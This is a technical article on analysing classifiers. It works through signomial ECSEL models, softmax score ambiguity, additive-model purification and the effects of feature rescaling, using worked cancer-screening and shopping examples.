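# Formal interpretability properties for classifiers: feature effects, decision boundaries and explanations of single predictions

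## What it means to be able to analyse a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed number of classes. The input is a list of features, recorded properties such as a patient's age or the length of a customer's visit to a website. The classes are labels such as "cancer" and "no cancer". People usually build classifiers through supervised learning, in which an algorithm searches for a function that fits examples with known labels. That function then labels new cases. Banks and hospitals rely on classifiers, and the people who run these classifiers or live with their decisions often want to know how a classifier behaves and why it gave a particular answer. The field that tries to answer these questions is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI.

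How well anyone can answer questions about a classifier depends on the kind of function it is. A few lines of algebra are enough for some classifiers, but for others no known method reaches a guaranteed answer in a reasonable time, even though anyone can inspect every number inside the model.

### Scores, probabilities and the boundary

Many classifiers compute a number for each class before they settle on a label. This number is the score, written z_c(x) for class c at input x, and the predicted class is normally the one with the highest score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

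p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_r exp(z_r(x))

Scores can be negative or larger than one. The probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

With two classes the formula reduces to p₁(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁(x) − z₀(x)))), so only the difference between the scores matters. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is called the sigmoid. Many two-class models compute only one score, z(x), apply the sigmoid to it, and predict class 1 if the result reaches a threshold. The obvious threshold is 0.5, but people often choose another, especially when one class is rare. In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a model to predict which visitors to an online shop would buy, and chose a threshold of 0.559. The sigmoid reaches 0.559 at a score of about 0.24, so the model classifies a visitor with a score of 0.1 as a non-buyer even though the score is positive.

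The margin is the difference between the scores of two classes at an input. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For two classes under softmax, these are the inputs where the margin is zero. Some textbooks use "margin" for a different quantity, the distance from an input to the boundary. A doctor who knows only that two scores differ by 2 cannot tell how far a patient's measurements would have to move before the label changed.

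### A classifier small enough to work by hand

ECSEL, short for Explainable Classification via Signomial Equation Learning, is a classifier whose scores are signomials: sums of terms, each a coefficient times a product of features raised to real powers. Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate it with an invented cancer-screening model. It has three features, tumour size (x₁), biomarker level (x₂) and imaging irregularity (x₃), and two scores, z₀ for no cancer and z₁ for cancer:

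z₀ = 0.8 · x₁^(−1.2) · x₃^(−0.6) + 0.6 · x₂^(−1.5) · x₃^(−0.4)

z₁ = 0.7 · x₁^(1.6) · x₃^(0.8) + 0.5 · x₂^(1.8) · x₃^(0.4)

All the exponents in z₀ are negative, so the no-cancer score falls as any of the three measurements rises. All the exponents in z₁ are positive, so the cancer score rises. Within each score one term combines size with irregularity and the other combines the biomarker with irregularity, which stands for two separate routes to a diagnosis. Four invented patients go with the model, and the formulas give them these values:

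| Patient | (x₁, x₂, x₃) | z₀ | z₁ | Margin z₁ − z₀ | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-cancer | (0.7, 0.7, 0.8) | 2.52 | 0.57 | −1.95 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | (1.4, 1.4, 1.2) | 0.82 | 2.37 | +1.56 | 0.83 |
| Size-driven | (3, 1, 2) | 0.60 | 7.73 | +7.13 | 0.999 |
| Biomarker-driven | (1, 3, 2) | 0.62 | 5.99 | +5.37 | 0.995 |

Lumadjeng and colleagues write that the margin turns positive only for the size-driven and biomarker-driven patients, but their printed formulas also classify the mixed patient as a cancer case. The size term contributes about 1.4 to that patient's cancer score and the biomarker term about 1.0, against a no-cancer score of 0.82.

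### The main families of model

The simplest family is the linear model, which computes the score z(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ. Logistic regression applies the sigmoid to this score. The decision boundary is flat, so it is a line with two features and a plane with three.

An additive model replaces each product of weight and feature in a linear model with a function of that feature, z(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ). These functions, called shape functions, can be nonlinear. Some additive models also include a few functions of two features. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) distinguish three common kinds by whether the shape functions are splines (polynomials joined end to end), neural networks or boosted trees.

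A signomial score is a sum of terms of the form α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ ⋯ xₘ^βₘ. Because these terms can multiply features together, the effect of tumour size can depend on how irregular the image looks, unlike in an additive model. Real exponents require positive inputs, so ECSEL first rescales the features, for instance to the range from 1 to 10.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single features. An input follows these tests from the root to a leaf, which gives its label. Rule-based models consist of if-then rules. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds, decision sets and decision lists. A decision set assigns one class if any of its conditions holds and a default class otherwise, while a decision list assigns the class given by the first rule that fits.

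A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples rather than a formula of this sort, and gives a new input the majority label among the k closest examples. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of many trees, in the simplest case by majority vote. A ReLU network passes the input through layers that each compute weighted sums, and every layer except the last replaces negative results with zero.

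Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, divide interpretable models into those based on feature importance, rules or stored instances, and they classify ensembles and neural networks as opaque. This fairly reflects common opinion, but the boundary between interpretable and opaque models is not sharp. Molnar points out in *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, that people regard boosted trees as uninterpretable, yet restricting each tree to a single split yields something like an additive model.

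A signomial can be hard to analyse even though it has a closed form. Lumadjeng and colleagues prove that signomials with enough terms can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of positive inputs as closely as one likes, as neural networks can. A score with two terms fits on one line, but nobody could take in a score with two thousand.

### Three questions in place of a definition

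Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretable" means, so it is hard to say which of these families are interpretable. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many authors called their models interpretable without justifying the claim, and distinguished several meanings of the word. These included whether a person could step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time and whether each part of the model had an intuitive meaning. By the first standard, a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the concept as generally accepted to be subjective.

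Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77 per cent of the papers as proposing a new method and only 11 per cent as containing any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. The 12 per cent error rate is about as large as the share of papers found to contain a definition, so the exact share is uncertain, but such papers are clearly in the minority.

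Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the lack of theory matters for explanation methods, even though deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did well, because deep learning's rising predictive performance was a clear signal of progress and explanation methods have no comparable signal. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about three quarters found explanation methods at least moderately helpful, but 44 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

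A narrower notion gets around the dispute over the word. Call a classifier analysable if three questions about it have provable answers:

- How does each feature affect the output across the input space?
- Where does the decision boundary lie?
- Why did this particular input receive its label?

In the cancer model, a doctor might want to know whether a larger tumour always raises the probability of cancer, how much smaller the mixed patient's tumour would have to be for the label to change, and how much of the size-driven patient's score comes from tumour size. Proving the answers does not make them useful to the doctor. Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. Testing whether they can requires experiments with people.

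The three questions also concern the function, not the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-feature example in which x₁ equals the target y minus x₂, and x₂ has no statistical connection with y. Because x₁ + x₂ = y, the best linear model adds the two features with equal weight, and x₂ cancels the noise in x₁. Someone who reads the weight of x₂ correctly learns exactly how the model computes its output, but would be wrong to conclude that x₂ is a sign of the disease.

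Answers to the three questions can be global or local. "A larger tumour never lowers the cancer score" is global because it covers every possible patient, while "The mixed patient's label is cancer because of these two measurements" is local because it covers only one. Molnar uses "global" more loosely, for methods that describe average behaviour over a dataset, and an average can hide effects that run in opposite directions for different patients. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses the stricter sense. A set of features S is locally sufficient for an input x if every input that agrees with x on S receives the same class as x. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every x.

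### Two meanings of "formal"

Researchers use the word "formal" for two different kinds of answer. One kind is a closed-form expression in the model's parameters, obtained by differentiating or rearranging the formula for the score. The standard example is the linear model, where the weight of a feature is the change in the score per unit increase in that feature, at every input. The ECSEL properties are also of this kind.

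The other kind starts from a logical definition that does not refer to the model's formula. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, explain it with a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject submissions. A disappointed author could ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. The editor could instead reply that the system rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The values of those two features are a sufficient reason because they guarantee the class, whatever the values of the other features. A third option is to count, for example by reporting that the journal accepts one in twenty papers that cite none of its own articles.

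Barceló and colleagues call these explainability queries. Each query has the same definition for a decision tree as for a neural network, but the difficulty of computing the answer varies between families of classifiers. Difficulty here means how fast the running time grows with the size of the model and the number of features. One can always test a sufficient reason over yes-or-no features by trying every combination of the remaining features, but thirty remaining features have more than a billion combinations. Some families have a faster algorithm whose running time grows only as a polynomial, while for others the problem is NP-hard or worse, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve a large class of problems for which most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

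On this basis, Barceló and colleagues rank one family of models as more interpretable than another for a given query if the query falls into a strictly lower complexity class for the first. They do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, but it has the merit of not relying on a model's reputation for being interpretable. Ordyniak and colleagues found some queries intractable even for rule-based models that are easy to read, and Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz found the same for additive models.

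In this second branch, often called formal explainable AI, a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is also called an abductive explanation. Its counterpart, the contrastive reason, is a set of features that can be altered, with the others fixed, to change the class. One can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the k closest examples, but *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that these may be too complex to compare by eye when each has hundreds of features. A short list of decisive features is easier to check, so sufficient and contrastive reasons can be useful even for a model this simple.

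Neither kind of formality replaces the other. A closed form gives a quantity, such as how fast the cancer score rises with tumour size, but only where the formula is tractable. A sufficient reason makes sense for any classifier, including one with no scores, but it has no degrees, because the label either stays the same under all changes to the other features or it does not.

### The seven ECSEL properties

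Lumadjeng and colleagues set out seven properties that describe what can be answered about a classifier in closed form, and prove that every ECSEL classifier has them. One recurring quantity is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in a positive score per 1% change in a feature, in the limit of small changes. The other is the log-gradient, which is the change in the score itself per unit change in the logarithm of a feature.

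| Property | Name | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Global feature attribution | Where a class score is positive, its elasticity for each feature is a weighted average of that feature's exponents, with the terms' shares of the score as weights. |
| G2 | Counterfactual reasoning | Multiplying one feature by any positive factor changes the score by an amount that follows exactly from the old terms and the exponents. |
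| G3 | Gradient-based sensitivity | For a small proportional change in a feature, the score changes by roughly that proportion times the log-gradient. |
| D1 | Decision boundary sensitivity | The margin between two classes responds to a feature at a rate equal to the difference between the two log-gradients. |
| D2 | Direct probability competition | A feature raises the probability of a class only where its log-gradient for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes. |
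| L1 | Exact log-space additivity | The logarithm of a single positive term splits exactly into a baseline value plus one amount per feature. |
| L2 | Gradient-based local attributions | For a score with several terms, the log-gradients at a baseline give an approximate amount per feature. |

These are properties of a classifier. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews a separate literature that uses the same word for properties of explanations, such as how stable an explanation is or how much effort it takes to read.

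Two of the names can mislead. "Global" in G1 means that one formula works at every input with a positive score. The formula can still give different values at different inputs, and with several terms the elasticity of tumour size differs from patient to patient. "Counterfactual" in G2 refers to the effect of a change chosen in advance. Elsewhere, a counterfactual is an altered input, usually close to the original, that receives a different class. G2 alone does not find such an input.

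Any model with smooth scores has some version of four of the seven properties, because G3, D1 and L2 need only the first derivatives of the scores, and D2 needs those and softmax. The power-law form of signomials matters for G1, G2 and L1, where the exponents themselves appear in the answer.

### Four tests for an answer

Provable answers can still differ greatly in strength, and four tests can be used to compare them. The simplest test is whether the answer is exact. L1 is exact because it is an identity. L2 is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, so its error grows as the patient's values move further from the baseline.

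The answer also holds over a particular region, which may be a single input, its near neighbourhood or the whole input space. G1, for example, requires a positive score. The cancer model always meets this condition because all its coefficients are positive. Lumadjeng and colleagues also trained ECSEL to detect fraudulent payments, and one of that model's two terms has a coefficient of −0.07. A negative term can pull the score to zero or below, and the elasticity does not exist at such inputs.

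The third consideration is how much computation an answer requires. It may take one pass through the formula, a calculation that grows manageably with the number of features, or a search that may never finish.

The last test is whether an answer concerns the classifier itself or only the way it is written down. Suppose a hospital labels a patient "cancer" exactly when both tumour size and biomarker level are high. One decision tree for this rule tests size at the root and another tests the biomarker at the root, but they agree on every patient. "Tumour size comes first" is true of only one tree, so it cannot be a fact about the classifier. A sufficient reason passes this test because its definition refers only to inputs and labels. Scores can mislead more easily than trees, since two models with different scores and different elasticities can give every patient the same probability.

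## Checking what the scores and feature scales determine

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores themselves are not unique. Suppose someone adds the same function h(x) to the score of every class. Each exponential in the softmax formula gains the factor exp(h(x)), which cancels:

exp(z_c + h) / Σ_r exp(z_r + h) = exp(h) · exp(z_c) / (exp(h) · Σ_r exp(z_r)) = p_c

Nothing restricts h, so it could depend on a feature that the classifier otherwise ignores, such as the patient's house number. Every class score would then change with the house number, even though the predictions would not.

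Two sets of scores that produce the same softmax probabilities can differ only by a function common to all classes. The probabilities determine the margin between any two classes, since log(p_c / p_r) = z_c − z_r, and if two sets of scores have the same margins, the difference between them is the same for every class.

### Rewriting the cancer model

The cancer score contains the biomarker term 0.5 · x₂^(1.8) · x₃^(0.4). Subtracting this term from both scores gives a new pair:

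z₀′ = 0.8 · x₁^(−1.2) · x₃^(−0.6) + 0.6 · x₂^(−1.5) · x₃^(−0.4) − 0.5 · x₂^(1.8) · x₃^(0.4)

z₁′ = 0.7 · x₁^(1.6) · x₃^(0.8)

Both are still signomials, and every patient keeps the same probability of cancer. For the mixed patient, the two versions give these values:

| Quantity | Original scores | Rewritten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer score | 2.37 | 1.39 |
| No-cancer score | 0.82 | −0.17 |
| Biomarker elasticity of the cancer score | 0.75 | 0 |
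| Biomarker elasticity of the no-cancer score | −0.62 | undefined |
| Biomarker log-gradient of the cancer score | 1.77 | 0 |
| Biomarker log-gradient of the no-cancer score | −0.51 | −2.28 |
| Margin | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Biomarker log-gradient of the margin | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Biomarker log-gradient of the cancer probability | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under both the original and the rewritten scores, a 1% rise in the biomarker raises this patient's probability of cancer by about a third of a percentage point. But a doctor who read only the rewritten cancer score would conclude that the biomarker is irrelevant to a cancer diagnosis.

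The general proof takes a few lines. Write G_c,j for the log-gradient of class c's score with respect to feature j, and H_j for that of h. Adding h turns each G_c,j into G_c,j + H_j. The margin sensitivity in D1 is a difference between two log-gradients, so H_j drops out:

(G_c,j + H_j) − (G_c′,j + H_j) = G_c,j − G_c′,j

H_j drops out of D2 as well, because the probabilities add up to 1:

(G_c,j + H_j) − Σ_r p_r (G_r,j + H_j) = G_c,j − Σ_r p_r G_r,j

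The other five properties can change when the scores are rewritten. The elasticity in G1 becomes (G_c,j + H_j) / (z_c + h), which can take almost any value. G3 and L2 use the log-gradient of one score, so they shift with H_j. G2 predicts the score after a feature has changed, and that score now includes h. Doubling the mixed patient's biomarker raises the original cancer score from 2.37 to 4.82 but leaves the rewritten one at 1.39. L1 splits up a single term, which rewriting can remove.

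The theorem of Lumadjeng and colleagues holds for both versions, because it applies to whatever scores the model has. ECSEL minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute exponents. That sum is 8.3 for both versions, because the rewriting only moves a term from one class to the other. If the model may use three terms per class, the most that Lumadjeng and colleagues allowed in their benchmark, the two versions have exactly the same training loss, so minimising the loss does not favour either one.

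Other penalties do select one version. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study models that predict the activity of DNA and protein sequences, and use the physics term "gauge freedom" for parameter changes that affect no prediction. They show that a penalty on squared parameters selects a unique version of a linear model. However, the penalty also changes the model's predictions, so it is not a neutral way to choose a version.

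Neural networks with a softmax output have the same ambiguity. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", though many methods for highlighting the important pixels of an image rely on them. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), adding the same quantity to all of an image classifier's scores radically changed the heatmap from Grad-CAM, one such method, while the probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them stayed the same. Explanations based on scores and those based on probabilities can also disagree when nobody has tampered with the model. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that a feature that happens to raise all the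 scores at the same rate has a gradient in every score and no effect on any probability.

In practice, though, the score gradients of trained image classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also carry information about what typical images of each class look like, and the gradient maps improved when they trained networks to model the images better. If so, the gradients would carry more information about the images in a class than about how the network tells classes apart.

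The safest remedy for ECSEL is to apply the properties to the margin. The margin is the difference between two signomials, which is itself a signomial, so G2, G3 and L2 apply to it unchanged. However, G1 then works only where the margin is positive, which in the cancer model means only for patients classified as cancer cases. L1 no longer splits the whole margin, since even two single-term scores have a two-term margin.

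A two-class model with a single sigmoid score, such as Lumadjeng and colleagues' shopping model, avoids the problem because its score must equal log(p₁ / p₀). If only the labels have to stay the same, and not the probabilities, the scores can still change. For example, doubling both cancer scores doubles every margin sensitivity but changes no label at a threshold of 0.5.

### Additive models with three or more classes

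People usually read an additive model by looking at its shape functions. In a two-class model with one score, a rising curve means a rising probability. With three or more classes, a rising curve no longer implies this, because adding the same function g_i(x_i) to feature i's shape function in every class leaves every prediction unchanged. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) plots six versions of a model with one feature and three classes. All the curves rise in one version, all fall in another and they oscillate in a third, yet the six models make identical predictions. In each, the probability of class A rises throughout, while those of B and C fall.

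Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms for choosing among the versions. Monotonicity requires each curve to agree in direction with the probability of its class. This means that at each value v of feature i, the product of the slope of class k's curve and the average slope of log p_k over inputs with x_i = v must not be negative. Smoothness selects the version with the least total variation, defined as the sum of the squared slopes and squared jumps of all the curves. It is meant to remove artificial jumps so that readers can take the remaining ones seriously.

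Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability finds a suitable version of the curves by calculating how much to add to their slopes at each feature value. Suppose three curves have slopes 6, 2 and 1 at some point, and every input with that feature value has class probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The slope of log p_k is the curve's own slope minus the probability-weighted average slope, here 1.7, so the log-probabilities have slopes 4.3, 0.3 and −0.7. The third log-probability falls even though its curve rises. Subtracting the average from every slope always satisfies monotonicity, which proves that a solution exists.

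The method subtracts 2 from each slope, leaving 4, 0 and −1, because 2 is the closest value to the average, 3, that monotonicity allows. Subtracting 3 would give the smoothest curves, with slopes of 3, −1 and −2, but the middle curve would then fall while its probability rises. Adding up the slope changes along the feature's range gives the function g_i. With two classes, the same procedure splits the single score into two mirror-image halves.

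The example also shows that the monotonicity axiom is weak. The middle curve is now flat while its probability rises, which the axiom allows because it only forbids the two from moving in opposite directions. The axiom also applies to an average over inputs, so a particular patient's probability may move in the opposite direction to the curve.

Still, the choice of version matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on all live births in the United States in 2011, with one class for surviving infants, ten for the leading causes of death and one for other causes. The usual plots subtract the survival curve from all the others, and they show the risk from each of the eleven causes falling as birthweight rises to 3,000 grams. A medical expert asked why the causes did not differ more. After the processing, the curve for accidental death is lower for the smallest babies, and the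 curve for congenital malformations peaks at about 1,500 grams.

The usual plots correctly showed margins relative to survival, which do not change when the same function is added to every class's score. Although the classifier determines these margins, they may not be what the reader wants to know. Compared with a larger baby, a very small one can have a higher risk of accidental death relative to its chance of survival but a lower probability of dying in an accident, because other causes of death are much more likely.

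### Separating single-feature effects from interactions

Additive models with some two-feature functions have their own ambiguity, even with a single score, because part of a two-feature function can move into a one-feature function or the constant without changing the total. The simplest case needs only one feature. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) describes a model that adds a constant to an effect for the letter A or B. A constant of 0 with effects 0 and 2 gives the same outputs as a constant of 1 with effects −1 and 1. Under the second convention, the constant is the average output and the effects are deviations from it. Posfai and colleagues show that other conventions measure everything from a chosen reference sequence, and that the difference between two letters' effects at the same position is the same under every convention.

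*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to interactions. The functional ANOVA splits a function into a constant, one-feature functions (main effects) and interactions, so that each interaction contains only what the simpler pieces cannot express. The paper gives an algorithm for this, called purification, for models that are constant within each cell of a grid, such as sums of trees. The algorithm computes the mean of every row and column of an interaction table, moves each mean into the matching main effect, and repeats until all the means are zero.

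Suppose a hospital rule gives a score of 1 if a patient has both a large tumour and a high biomarker level, and 0 otherwise. At first the rule is entirely in the interaction table, and all four combinations count equally. The row means are 0 for a small tumour and 0.5 for a large one. Moving them into the tumour effect leaves 0 and 0 in the small-tumour row, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the large-tumour row. The column means, now −0.25 for a low biomarker level and 0.25 for a high one, move into the biomarker effect. Finally, the tumour effect's mean of 0.25 moves into the constant.

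| Tumour | Biomarker | Constant | Tumour effect | Biomarker effect | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Small | High | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Large | Low | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Large | High | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

After purification, a rule that requires at least one of the two signs has the same main effects as the rule that requires both. Its constant is 0.75 and its interaction is negated. These are the only differences, although "both" and "either" look like different kinds of interaction.

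Purification gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen a weight for each combination. If one patient in five has a large tumour and half have a high biomarker level, independently of each other, the gap between the effects of high and low biomarker levels shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, because a high level matters less often even though the rule is unchanged. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of weights considerably altered the strength of main effects in models trained to imitate COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. They recommend weighting by the true distribution of the data, which in practice people can only estimate.

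Their California housing model shows why purification is still worth doing. Before purification, the interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a neural network whose components are unique from the start. The paper reports that these components vary much less between training runs than those of earlier networks.

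Whether features interact depends on which output we split. The product x₁ · x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. A single-term ECSEL score therefore has interactions between its features on the score scale but none on the logarithmic scale that L1 uses.

### What an exponent means after rescaling

The shopping model has one sigmoid score with a single term, so its score is unique and, by G1, each feature has a constant elasticity equal to its exponent. The exponent is 0.47 for PageValues, a measure of how valuable the visited pages are to the shop. Doubling the PageValues input to the model therefore multiplies the score by 2^0.47, or 1.39. If that input is a rescaled version of PageValues, doubling the original value may not have the same effect.

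The exponent applies to the rescaled feature, however, and not to the recorded number. PageValues runs from 0 to 361 in the data, and ECSEL maps this range to 1 to 10, so the model receives s = 1 + 9x/361. When x doubles from 10 to 20, s rises from 1.25 to 1.50, and the score grows by a factor of only (1.50/1.25)^0.47, which is about 1.09. The elasticity with respect to the recorded value is

0.47 · (9x/361) / (1 + 9x/361)

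It is zero at x = 0, about 0.09 at x = 10 and 0.42 at the top of the range, and it never reaches 0.47. The formula also uses the largest value in the training data, so one unusual session can change what the exponent means. If the maximum had been 100, the same exponent would have given a factor of 1.20 for the same doubling.

Comparing exponents across features can also mislead. Lumadjeng and colleagues prove that a single-term score responds more strongly to the feature with the larger absolute exponent when features change by the same proportion, but their proof applies to the rescaled features. For example, one yes-or-no feature records whether a visitor has been to the site before, and rescaling turns "no" into 1 and "yes" into 10. Its exponent is only −0.04, but changing "no" to "yes" multiplies the score by 10^(−0.04), or 0.91. This 9% fall is as large as the rise from doubling PageValues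 from 10 to 20, even though the feature's exponent is less than a tenth the size of PageValues' exponent.

Shifting a feature's scale can change its elasticity, but a change of units alone does not, because multiplying a feature by a constant leaves proportional changes the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found a similar effect in two networks that read handwritten digits and compute the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients agreed, but their gradients multiplied by the input did not. An elasticity is a gradient multiplied by the input and divided by the score, so it has the same weakness.

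A baseline tied to an actual case helps. Methods that measured changes from a black image agreed across the two networks, but those that measured from the number zero did not. Likewise, if the baseline is a particular session, the L1 amounts for a single-term score do not depend on the feature scale, because each amount is the exact change in the log-score when one feature moves from its value in that session to its present value. L2 still depends on the feature scale because it uses a straight-line approximation, which changes with the scale used.

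Taking logarithms before training causes a larger error. In the fraud model, the account balance before a payment has an exponent of 1.42, which Lumadjeng and colleagues describe as a superlinear relationship. But they had already replaced the balance with its logarithm and standardised the result. The exponent therefore applies to an expression of the form a + b · log(balance), and the result grows more slowly than any positive power of the balance when the balance is large. The model may well associate large balances with fraud, but the exponent does not support the claim that the association is superlinear.

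Explanations computed by sampling also depend on how the features are encoded. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can be added. They kept the classifier fixed and grouped ages into twelve bands. For one person in an income dataset, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth, and in some cases it moved by as many as 20 places. An age of 30 may stand out among loan applicants even if "under 50" does not. A lender could use such grouping to hide how much its decisions depend on age.

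### Features built from other features

The factor of 1.09 for PageValues assumes that every other feature stays fixed, which is impossible for most visitors. Lumadjeng and colleagues built a second feature, PageValues per ExitRate, by dividing PageValues by the rate at which visitors leave the site from the pages viewed and capping the result at 1,000. A third feature, ShopIntensity, is a weighted sum of PageValues, the number of product pages visited and the share of product pages among all pages. PageValues therefore enters the formula in three places, and if it doubles while the ratio is below the cap, either the ratio or the exit rate must also change.

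When PageValues rises from 10 to 20 for a visitor with an exit rate of 0.04, the ratio rises from 250 to 500. If the ratio spans its full range from 0 to 1,000 in the training data, its rescaled value rises from 3.25 to 5.5, which multiplies the score by 1.77 because the ratio's exponent is 1.09. PageValues also multiplies the score directly by 1.09, which brings the total factor to 1.93, and ShopIntensity, which also has a positive exponent, increases it further. The exponent of PageValues therefore accounts for only a small part of its effect on the score. If PageValues instead rises from 50 to 100 at the same exit rate, the ratio is at its cap before and after, so it contributes nothing to the change.

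Features built from other features also make the exponents hard to determine. Without the rescaling and the cap, the three factors would be PageValues^0.47 · ExitRates^(−0.41) · (PageValues/ExitRates)^1.09, which equals PageValues^1.56 · ExitRates^(−1.50) with no ratio at all. Infinitely many divisions between these two would leave every visitor's score unchanged. The rescaling makes the equality only approximate, but the data may still barely favour one division over another. When Lumadjeng and colleagues weakened the penalty on exponents, the exponent of PageValues rose to 0.63, that of ExitRates went to −0.62 and that of the ratio fell to 1.05, while accuracy barely changed. All three moved in the direction that such a trade-off would produce, although the new model also used more features. Lumadjeng and colleagues take the ratio's large exponent as evidence that it outperforms its ingredients,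 but the penalty could also explain it, because one exponent on the ratio can have the same effect as two on its parts and be penalised less.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, call the same problem concurvity, meaning that some function of one feature is nearly a sum of functions of the others. Moving any multiple of that function between the shape functions then has little effect on predictions. In a simulation where one feature was roughly the square of another, they trained one model with each feature and obtained different curves, with test errors of 0.528 and 0.539. Purification-style constraints do not remove this ambiguity. The models here agree only on inputs that respect the relationship between the features, whereas models that differ by a function added to all class scores agree at every possible input. Real visitors produce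 only inputs that respect the relationship, so the data cannot distinguish the models.

For PageValues, the practical approach is to substitute the definitions of the built features into the formula, change a quantity the website records, and recompute the score. The result is less simple than an exponent, but it describes a visitor who could exist.

### Checklist before reading a model

- Count the scores. If each class has its own, read feature effects from margins or probabilities, or state the convention that fixes the scores.
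- For an additive model with three or more classes, check whether its curves show the probability of each class or only a comparison with one base class.
- If the model contains interactions, purify them, and report both the data distribution and the output scale used.
- Write down every step between a recorded value and the number the model receives, including minimums, maximums, caps and logarithms.
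- Describe effects as changes between two recorded values, such as PageValues going from 10 to 20, and not as bare exponents.
- List the features computed from other features. Change the recorded quantities and let everything built from them change too.
- When in doubt, rewrite the model without changing its predictions and repeat the reading. If the answer changes, it was a fact about the formula.

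## Describing how each feature acts across the input space

The form of a feature's effect depends on the type of model. It is a single number in a linear model, a formula in a signomial, a curve in an additive model and a set of steps in a decision tree. Most neural networks have no readable description of a feature's whole effect, but researchers can sometimes prove its direction. When they can't, they use averages over the data.

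### Signomial scores

Write t_k for the k-th term of a signomial score, and β_kj for the exponent of feature x_j in that term. Multiplying x_j by a factor q multiplies the term by q^β_kj, because (q · x_j)^β = q^β · x_j^β and nothing else in the term changes. Adding up the terms gives property G2:

z_new = Σ_k q^β_kj · t_k

The mixed patient's cancer score is the sum of a size term of 1.39 and a biomarker term of 0.99. Doubling the tumour size multiplies the size term by 2^1.6, or 3.03, and leaves the biomarker term unchanged, so the score rises from 2.37 to 5.19. The formula is useful mainly because it covers every value of q at once. Lumadjeng and colleagues stress that it also avoids re-evaluating the model, but this saves little, since anyone can rerun any classifier on an altered input.

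G3 is the version for small changes. If q = 1 + ε, then q^β is approximately 1 + βε, with an error of order ε², and G2 becomes

z_new ≈ z + ε · G_j, where G_j = Σ_k β_kj · t_k

G_j is the log-gradient. Differentiation gives the same result because x_j^β equals exp(β · log x_j), so the derivative of t_k with respect to log x_j is β_kj · t_k. For the mixed patient, the log-gradient of the cancer score for tumour size is 1.6 × 1.39 = 2.22. If the tumour is 10% larger, the approximation gives a score of 2.595 and the exact formula gives 2.602. If the tumour doubles in size, the approximation gives 4.59 and the exact formula gives 5.19.

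Dividing the log-gradient by the score, where the score is positive, gives the elasticity in G1:

E_j = G_j / z = Σ_k (t_k / z) · β_kj

With a single term, t_k / z is 1 and the elasticity equals the exponent at every input. With several terms, the weights are the terms' shares of the score, which change from patient to patient. These are the values for the cancer score:

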